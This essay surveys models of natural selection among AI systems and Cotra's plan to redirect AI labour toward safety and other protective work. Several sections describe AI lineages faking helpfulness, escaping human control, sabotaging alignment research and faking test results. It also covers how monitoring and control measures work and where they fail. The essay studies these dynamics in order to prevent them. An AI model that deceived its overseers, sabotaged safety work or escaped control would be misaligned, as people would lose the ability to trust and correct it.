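Dan Hendrycks made the best-known argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies each variant leaves, and AI systems can have all three. Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armed forces would favour systems that took over human roles, deceived people and gathered power, because a company that held such systems back would lose to one that didn't.

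In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is not compelling as it stands, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. A virus spreads if it can infect people, whatever they think of it, but a language model spreads when a developer decides to copy it, and the developer may want obedience. Their reply is good as long as developers choose carefully and can see what they are choosing.

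*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) shows how selection can produce something nobody asked for. The researchers put 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 into a market for arithmetic. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

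Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid only for wrong answers, at 500 units each, and in the other they paid only for the text they wrote, at 1 unit per token. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. They ran each market ten times.

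| Market | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nothing there penalised correct answers, because reasoning takes tokens and agents that wrote less also reasoned less. No agent could have schemed to cause this, since none knew the payment rule, remembered earlier rounds or received any feedback.

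The third row tests whether rewriting prompts changes behaviour by itself. When agents were replaced at random, accuracy tended to rise, though with ten runs the change could have been luck. Rewriting therefore can't explain the collapse.

Both markets were harsh. An average agent in the token market initially lost about 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Real customers would also notice if nine answers in ten were wrong, so the result is more relevant to work they can't easily check, such as a long legal review, where they see the price but not a missed clause. The experiment didn't test whether agents would evolve to seek power, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they expected to change together.

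### Can buyers weed out selfish machines?

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether ordinary market prices would stop machines that put their own reproduction first. Each machine in their model uses electricity to produce output, and its software devotes the first *h* units to copies of itself and the rest to goods for people. Machines wear out, so the economy needs each one to make exactly one replacement, which makes *h* = 1 the best software.

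Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with *h* = 1.01. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can price those machines at zero. A firm that owns one then gains nothing by making more of them, so it gives the machine less electricity and the line dies out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty machine gets as much electricity as the others and makes 1% more copies. Starting from 1% of machines, its line would make up half after about 460 generations if the advantage stayed the same. The only stable outcome in this case is that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

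In the intermediate case, buyers see a signal of how many copies a machine made, but the signal contains some random error. Surprisingly, Ely and Szentes find that only the catastrophic outcome is stable, however small the error. This is because as a fault gets smaller, it becomes very hard to see, and the penalty that prices impose shrinks faster than the advantage the fault gives.

A hypothetical formula shows how a market penalty can eliminate a large fault but let a small one spread. Suppose a fault makes a machine produce an extra fraction *d* of copies, and the market's penalty reduces its copies by a fraction 10*d*². A 20% fault gains 20% and loses 40%, so it dies out. A 1% fault gains 1% and loses only 0.1%, so it spreads. A penalty ten times as severe would stop the 1% fault from spreading, but a 0.1% fault would still gain 0.1% and lose only 0.01%.

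The model lets owners cut off the electricity but not repair the software. This omission is important because developers retrain and replace AI models all the time, and can do so as soon as drift becomes visible. The result is also about stability rather than speed, and a fault of 0.1% could take thousands of generations to matter. I am convinced by the narrower claim that tests which catch large faults can leave small ones to build up.

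### Can machines discipline one another?

In Ely and Szentes's model, people still run the firms. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes people from control and asks whether AI agents could keep one another generous. In this model, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. How much each farm invests determines which farms' rules are copied when old farms die.

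A farm that gives away half its beer has half as much to invest as a selfish one, so unconditional generosity dies out. Generous farms could punish selfish ones by refusing to trade with them. But a farm that shares and still trades with selfish farms can avoid losing trades, and it may spread until nobody is left to punish selfishness. Farms could also refuse to trade with those that don't punish, but that rule has the same enforcement problem. Chassang proves that any fixed number of such levels of punishment can break down, but that a rule can resist a few invaders if it also requires trading partners to follow the same rule, because any farm that weakens it loses its partners.

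Chassang then tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna run 100 farms for 100 rounds, repeating the test ten times for each set of starting rules. The agents wrote their rules in plain language and revised them after every round.

| Starting rules | Beer produced | Share given to humans | Beer given to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give at least half to humans | 17,016 | 14% | 2,371 |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't give | 15,787 | 22% | 3,412 |
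| Also refuse to trade with farms that aren't selective | 13,034 | 27% | 3,472 |

The strictest rules raised humans' share, but the farms refused so many trades that humans got hardly any more beer than under the second set. Over the last 20 rounds the share fell to about 6% under all three sets of rules. The farms' promises to humans grew weaker or more conditional as the agents filled their short lists of rules with advice about seeds and growth, though the farms seldom became openly selfish.

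Strict farms do badly because they need a majority of more than two thirds to grow faster than selfish farms. Suppose strict farms give away half their beer, and both kinds trade only with their own kind. If a fraction *u* of farms is selfish, a selfish farm finds a partner with probability *u* and invests everything, while a strict farm finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests half. The strict farms therefore grow faster only when (1 − *u*)/2 is greater than *u*, which means *u* must be below one third. With rare random changes in both directions, Chassang's formula implies that even a population of ten farms would be in the strict state only about 0.2% of the time in the long run, and a population of 100 almost never.

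Chassang proposes a "pragmatic" type of farm. While pragmatic farms are a minority, they trade with everybody and give humans nothing. Once they are a majority, they refuse to trade with other types, and they start giving to humans when their majority is large enough. With suitable thresholds, this type can last in the mathematical model, and in the simulation it kept the human share higher for longer than the other rules did.

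This solution is awkward because a pragmatic farm in a minority behaves just like a selfish one. Testing it then would reveal nothing about its principles, and a selfish system could promise to be generous later. The farms can tell the difference only because Chassang lets them read each other's rules and assumes that they follow those rules. But as the previous section explained, nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

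### When helping people pays

People have a more active role in Lo and Zhao's model. AI systems that share weights form a lineage, and each instance is a fixed amount of computing power. In every cycle, an instance either puts all its resources into making more instances or uses some of them to help humans. Helping reduces the number of new instances it can finance by a fraction *c*.

In normal times, humans can reward an instance with extra resources worth a fraction *B* of that normal output. They reward a helpful instance with probability *s* and a selfish one, by mistake, with probability 1 − *s*. A helpful instance then produces 1 − *c* + *sB* successors for every one that an unrewarded selfish instance would make. A selfish instance produces 1 + (1 − *s*)*B* on average. Helping is at least as good when

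*r* × *B* ≥ *c*

where *r* = 2*s* − 1 measures how well humans direct their rewards. If this holds, lineages that always help grow fastest. With *c* at 10% and 90% accuracy, *r* is 0.8 and the reward must be worth at least 12.5%. With 60% accuracy, it must be worth 50%.

If humans reward at random, *s* is 50%, *r* is zero and no lineage gains by helping, even if AI systems depend heavily on people. A lineage that makes humanity healthier and richer may make people better able to look after machines, but its selfish competitors benefit equally without giving anything up.

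Helping can survive even when its rewards are too small to sustain it on their own. A security flaw or a power failure might stop every instance of a lineage at once, and the instances would then need restoring. If people restore helpful instances first, helping works as insurance against these shared failures.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, explain why such a lineage would do best by mixing its behaviour. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and every copy that does the unrewarded thing dies out. A single copy is most likely to survive a given generation if it does the task. But if all copies always do the task, the whole lineage dies the first time good conduct is rewarded. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies do the task and 20% behave well, even though the average copy then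 has only a 68% chance of surviving each generation.

In Lo and Zhao's model without normal rewards, the fraction of instances that help in the fastest-growing lineage is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *a*) / *r*

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, and *a* is how well a lineage can restore itself compared with how well humans can restore it. The table uses a 5% chance of failure, which means one every five years if cycles last three months, and a cost of 10%.

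| How accurately humans choose | Self-repair compared with human repair | Instances that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 38% |
| 75% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 25% | 26% |
| 90% | 25% | 8% |
| 100% | 53% | 0% |

Below about 74% accuracy, no instances help, even when lineages can't repair themselves. Once self-repair is a little over half as good as human repair, none help even at perfect accuracy. A mix of helping and not helping also requires instances to choose independently. If all copies of a model always did the same thing, the lineage would grow fastest with either all of them helping or none.

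### How the bargain breaks down

AI systems could learn to repair themselves. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can put resources into helping people or into its own repair capacity. As self-repair takes fewer resources, the fastest-growing lineages switch abruptly from helping people to building repair capacity, because each unit of resources goes to whichever protects them better.

Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a limited number of instances after a failure, each instance gets less help as the number of instances rises. Eventually, earning that help isn't worth the effort, provided that AI systems can keep growing without it.

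People may also stop checking which AI systems have been helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from helpful AI whether they check or not. In the model, people who don't check do better than those who do, and checking disappears. It can last if the people who check get some private benefit, but only once enough others are checking too. I think this is the weakest step when applied to real countries, where governments can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, as they do for food inspection.

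Even when some helpful AI activity survives, there may be too little of it to sustain human population growth. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity increases this growth, that selfish activity reduces it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for lasting population growth in only 52% of runs. The runs differed only in the timing of shared failures, and early failures gave the human population more time to grow. In this model, AI systems that cannot repair themselves at all can't drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population would restore fewer of them.

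The 52% figure depends on invented effects on human population growth, so it isn't a forecast. The condition *r* × *B* ≥ *c* is more robust because it only requires comparing what helpful and selfish systems gain.

People can also act before AI becomes independent by limiting the copies of systems they judge selfish, but harsher limits aren't always better. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, and humans misjudge 10% of systems. Honest helpers then grow fastest only if being judged selfish removes between 12% and 56% of a system's copies. If the penalty is weaker, openly selfish systems grow fastest. If it is stronger, fakers grow fastest, because honest systems lose more copies to mistaken judgements than fakers lose by faking help rather than giving it.

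The effect of such limits may also fade after they end. If helping makes a fully helpful lineage 5% smaller each cycle than it would otherwise be, and brings no benefit in return, then over 50 cycles (one human generation, in Lo and Zhao's terms) the lineage shrinks to about 8% of its former size relative to a selfish one.

### Selfish systems that arise by accident

If growth rates alone determined shares, the faster-growing side would eventually hold nearly all AI labour. The outcome can be less extreme if new models don't simply inherit the traits of the old ones. In EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, cooperative and uncooperative AI labour compete to build the next generation of AI. Uncooperative labour is work that makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to be uncooperative too. Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, while people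 and cooperative AI find and correct some of the faults.

Hendrycks expected uncooperative systems to spread more easily than cooperative ones. EleutherAI treats this as an open question, and in its central estimate neither kind has an advantage. The uncooperative share of AI labour still settles at about 25%, because accidents keep adding to it. That share would fall to just under 10% if accidents were half as common, if uncooperative systems were about 30% worse at reproducing their traits, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective.

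These shares are probably too high for current systems. EleutherAI sets its numbers as if all misbehaviour spread to later models, but acknowledges that this isn't true today. For example, an agent that fakes a test result usually doesn't affect its successor's training. It would if developers trained new models on the agent's work or let it design their training.

Failure in this model can come much sooner than the 46 years in the first example. On the median path that ends badly, uncooperative behaviour passes 20% when AI contributes ten times as much as people to building AI. EleutherAI extrapolates from current growth and estimates that this happens about 1.4 years after AI first contributes as much as people do. On the fastest paths it takes about five months.

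## Directing AI labour to protective work on purpose

If failure takes about 1.4 years, as it does on EleutherAI's median bad path, people could use that time to have AI work on protecting them.

In an October 2025 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, described a plan to move a large part of AI labour to protective work, which reduces the dangers of AI itself. The plan applies once AI can automate AI research, when Cotra expects developers by default to use nearly all AI labour to improve AI, run more of it and make more chips. Cotra attributes versions of the plan to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because all three give AI a growing role in their published safety plans. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher could also do safety and alignment research.

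Alignment research is the foundation of the plan, since each generation of AI would help people align and control the next. Cotra's list also includes cyberdefence. An AI good at finding weaknesses in a power grid could help engineers repair them before attackers used similar AI to break in. In biodefence, AI could help detect new germs, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment. AI might also help people make decisions together, for example by finding an agreement that both the United States and China would accept.

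People have often used a technology against the problems it created. Cars helped criminals, but police forces got cars too. Cotra thinks the same applies to AI but that people will have much less time. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarises the likely window as perhaps a year or less.

### A narrow window

The plan needs a period when AI is good enough to transform protective research but not yet strong enough to escape control. Cotra thinks this period would have to last at least six months to a year. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within weeks, people probably wouldn't notice in time.

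The order in which AI acquires skills also matters. AI learns fastest at tasks that give quick feedback, such as coding. Negotiation and moral philosophy don't, so AI may still be bad at them when it is already very good at AI research. Cotra is somewhat reassured that much safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning work, and says that safety researchers already get large speed-ups from AI. Even so, a given model may not be equally good at both. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #194* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Developers could use some of the redirected labour to train AI in the skills it lacks.

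Other preparations have to start before the window opens. Factories for protective equipment take time to build, even if a very capable AI designs them. A treaty between the United States and China may need years of discussion before politicians take the idea seriously. Cotra also wants governments to adopt AI early, so that regulators can keep up with the companies they regulate.

There may be less time for this than Cotra assumed. In 2025 she expected that AI would beat the best human experts at all remote computer work by the early 2030s. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario has an intelligence explosion in 2027. A stockpile that takes five years to build would not be ready by either date.

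### What a thousand extra researchers would add

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100,000 worker-equivalents of AI labour and the world has 1,000 human safety researchers. Moving 1% of the AI labour to safety would double the safety research workforce, but research output would rise by much less.

Somebody has to check the new work, because the systems doing it may be misaligned. If a person needs a quarter of a day to check one AI worker's daily output, checking takes up 250 of the human researchers. That leaves 1,750 workers doing research.

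Those workers also get in each other's way and have to move on to less promising ideas. Suppose the speed of thinking rises with the square root of the number of researchers. With 1.75 times as many, it rises by a factor of 1.32. Finally, suppose that projects used to spend 40% of their time waiting for experiments, which extra thinkers can't shorten. A project now takes

0.4 + 0.6/1.32 = 0.85

of its original time, so output rises by only 17%. The table applies the same assumptions to larger shares.

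| AI workers moved to safety | Checking | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 people check | 1.17 times |
| 4,000 | All 1,000 people check | 1.43 times |
| 50,000 | People check nothing | 2.07 times |
| Unlimited | People check nothing | 2.5 times |

With 4,000 AI workers, the human researchers spend all their time checking. A developer that used more would have to leave some work unchecked or have AI check it, and AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. Cotra sees this as a central difficulty of the plan, because checking everything slows the work down and checking too little may give AI the power to take over.

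AI research agents still need a lot of human help. OpenAI reported in September that humans had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully in the previous six months.

The last row shows that waiting for experiments limits output even when labour is unlimited and free. Safety researchers would therefore need chips to run experiments as well as AI workers to plan them. Theoretical work can also be delayed. Cotra points out that a hundred AIs can search for an insight in parallel, but they can't start looking for a second insight that builds on it until one of them has found the first.

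The same limits slow research on making AI more capable, and diminishing returns reduce the smaller effort's disadvantage. Under the square-root rule, a team with 1% as many researchers thinks a tenth as fast, rather than a hundredth.

Wiblin suggested in the interview that alignment research was the worst job to give an AI that might be misaligned. Cotra replied that such an AI would have reasons to sabotage other protective work too, such as biodefence if it wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon. She is right about the motive, but sabotage is easier to catch in some kinds of protective work than in alignment research. Engineers can test a repaired program by attacking it, but nobody has an equally good test of whether an alignment method will work on a much more capable system.

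Cotra is fairly optimistic about control techniques, which restrict and monitor a system so that people can get useful work from it without trusting it. She expects these techniques to work on early systems that are not yet vastly more intelligent than people.

### Why the share may stay small

Cotra thinks the most likely reason the plan would fail is that developers won't move much labour to safety. She guesses that a developer with 100,000 worker-equivalents might assign only 100 to it. In the example above, those 100 would enlarge the safety workforce by a tenth.

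One reason is competition, since a developer that moves labour to protective work has less for its next model, and its rivals may not move theirs. Anthropic's early safety policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company mainly justified its February 2026 revision of these policies by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

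The benefits of protective work also go mostly to people other than the developer. Suppose $10 million of AI labour would prevent $100 million of expected harm, 5% of which would have fallen on the developer. Doing the work would cost the developer $10 million and save it only $5 million, even though the world would gain a net $90 million.

Gleave (2025) argues in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that people are only as safe as the least safe model, so researchers should develop safety techniques that give companies a competitive advantage. This could work for a method that stops agents from faking test results, because customers want programs that work. It is less promising for research on the dangers of models that don't exist yet, because few customers would pay for that research.

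When Cotra gave the interview, none of the leading developers had said what fraction of its AI labour it would move to protective work. Wiblin suggested that they could all agree to spend half their computing power on such work, but Cotra thinks this would run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would need inspectors who could tell safety research from other research, which is hard because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, can make the model both safer and more useful. Cotra would prefer developers to raise the share gradually on a schedule, since large companies are bad at sudden changes. She also wants them to report how much human and AI labour goes to each kind of research.

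### What developers have promised and done

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it then had to a new team, Superalignment, that would work on controlling AI more intelligent than people. Fortune (2024) reports, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team never got it. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew, because the pledge was for a fixed amount. If computing power had tripled every year, the share would have fallen from 20% to less than 7% after one year and about 2% after two.

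A different 20% figure appeared in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If OpenAI monitored only half of its models' use, monitoring would take about 10% as much computing power as running the models. OpenAI says that detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This is AI labour spent on protection, but it monitors existing models rather than finding ways to make later ones safe.

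OpenAI also reports that the working weeks its staff recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth sped up after its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in July. The figure counts people's time and isn't enough to work out safety's share of all research. If total research time had stayed the same, a 77% rise could have taken that share from 5% to 9%, or from 20% to 35%.

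Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says only that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has since moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

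The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at developing later models. As worded, the rule still allows Anthropic to use the model for safety research during those two weeks. This makes it a small version of Cotra's plan, although older models can continue to work on capabilities.

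Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a developer trained a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover 8% of each six-month period and a 90-day wait about half.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement in which the companies made promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could make developers more careful, but none of them specifies how much protective work developers must do.

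### Paying for protective labour from outside

If developers don't direct enough AI labour to protective work, others could buy it. When interviewed, Cotra was a senior adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and more than 80% of its grant money went to salaries. She suggested that within a few years most of the grant money might go to AI labour instead, and that the foundation might spend billions of dollars very quickly once AI began to automate AI research.

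In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using agent labour that cost $2,400 a day. For $1 billion, a foundation could give about 1,140 researchers the same amount of agent labour for a year.

The price could rise sharply just when the foundation wanted to buy, because a developer could use the same chips to train its next model. Cotra suggests that a foundation could protect itself by holding shares in chip makers, which would probably rise too. It could also own chips, rent them out in normal times and take them back when needed. But it would still need a developer's permission to run the best models on them.

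Cotra expected competition to keep good models on sale, at least at first. But by late 2026, some developers were restricting access out of caution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, and The Business Times reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Such decisions could leave outside safety researchers with weaker models than the developers use, unless the developers make an exception for them.

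Governments could also pay for this work. The UK AI Security Institute already funds independent alignment research through The Alignment Project, which OpenAI contributed to in February 2026. The US government has an advantage as a buyer because it can require companies to fill defence orders first. It could more easily justify using this power for cyberdefence or biodefence than for general alignment research.

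### Slowing down instead

Slowing AI development would give people more time for protective work. Amodei argues that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and Amodei believes that people can build it safely.

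In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only if China doesn't pause too. He also finds no explanation for Amodei's belief that Anthropic can build AI safely, or would realise in time if it couldn't. These are good reasons not to rule out a pause that everyone joins, but they don't show how to get everyone to join.

Cotra thinks redirecting labour and pausing are compatible, and hopes people will do both. By default, nearly all AI labour would go to making more and better AI, while a full pause would reduce that share to zero. Redirection allows anything in between, and also gives people something useful to do with the time a pause provides.

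Moving labour away from capabilities research slows development. The table uses the same 100,000 worker-equivalents and assumes that AI would become uncontrollable after 12 months if they all worked on capabilities. The speed of capabilities research again depends on the square root of the number of workers.

| AI labour moved to protective work | Time until AI is uncontrollable | Protective work done by then |
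|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 months | 1,000 worker-years |
| 50% | 17 months | 71,000 worker-years |
| 90% | 38 months | 285,000 worker-years |
| 99% | 10 years | 990,000 worker-years |

Moving half the labour to protective work gets a lot of that work done but adds only five months to the transition. Cotra would like the transition to take 10 to 20 years, which in this example would require moving at least 99% of the labour. The figures also assume that every developer takes part and that the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Limits on chips or training could lengthen the transition without requiring developers to move so much labour, and some protective work, such as negotiating a treaty, needs time more than labour.

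But a slowdown alone doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time for protective work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. In the previous few weeks, by contrast, most of the Astra-class training had been for testing safety and security improvements.

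Cotra would also rather increase capabilities slowly than stop for ten years and then make a sudden jump. If developers concentrated on the right skills, a little more progress might produce AI that was much better at biodefence and still controllable. Such AI would help only if people could get honest work out of it. Cotra says that if AI sabotaged protective work and control techniques failed, people would have to slow down and solve the problems without its help.
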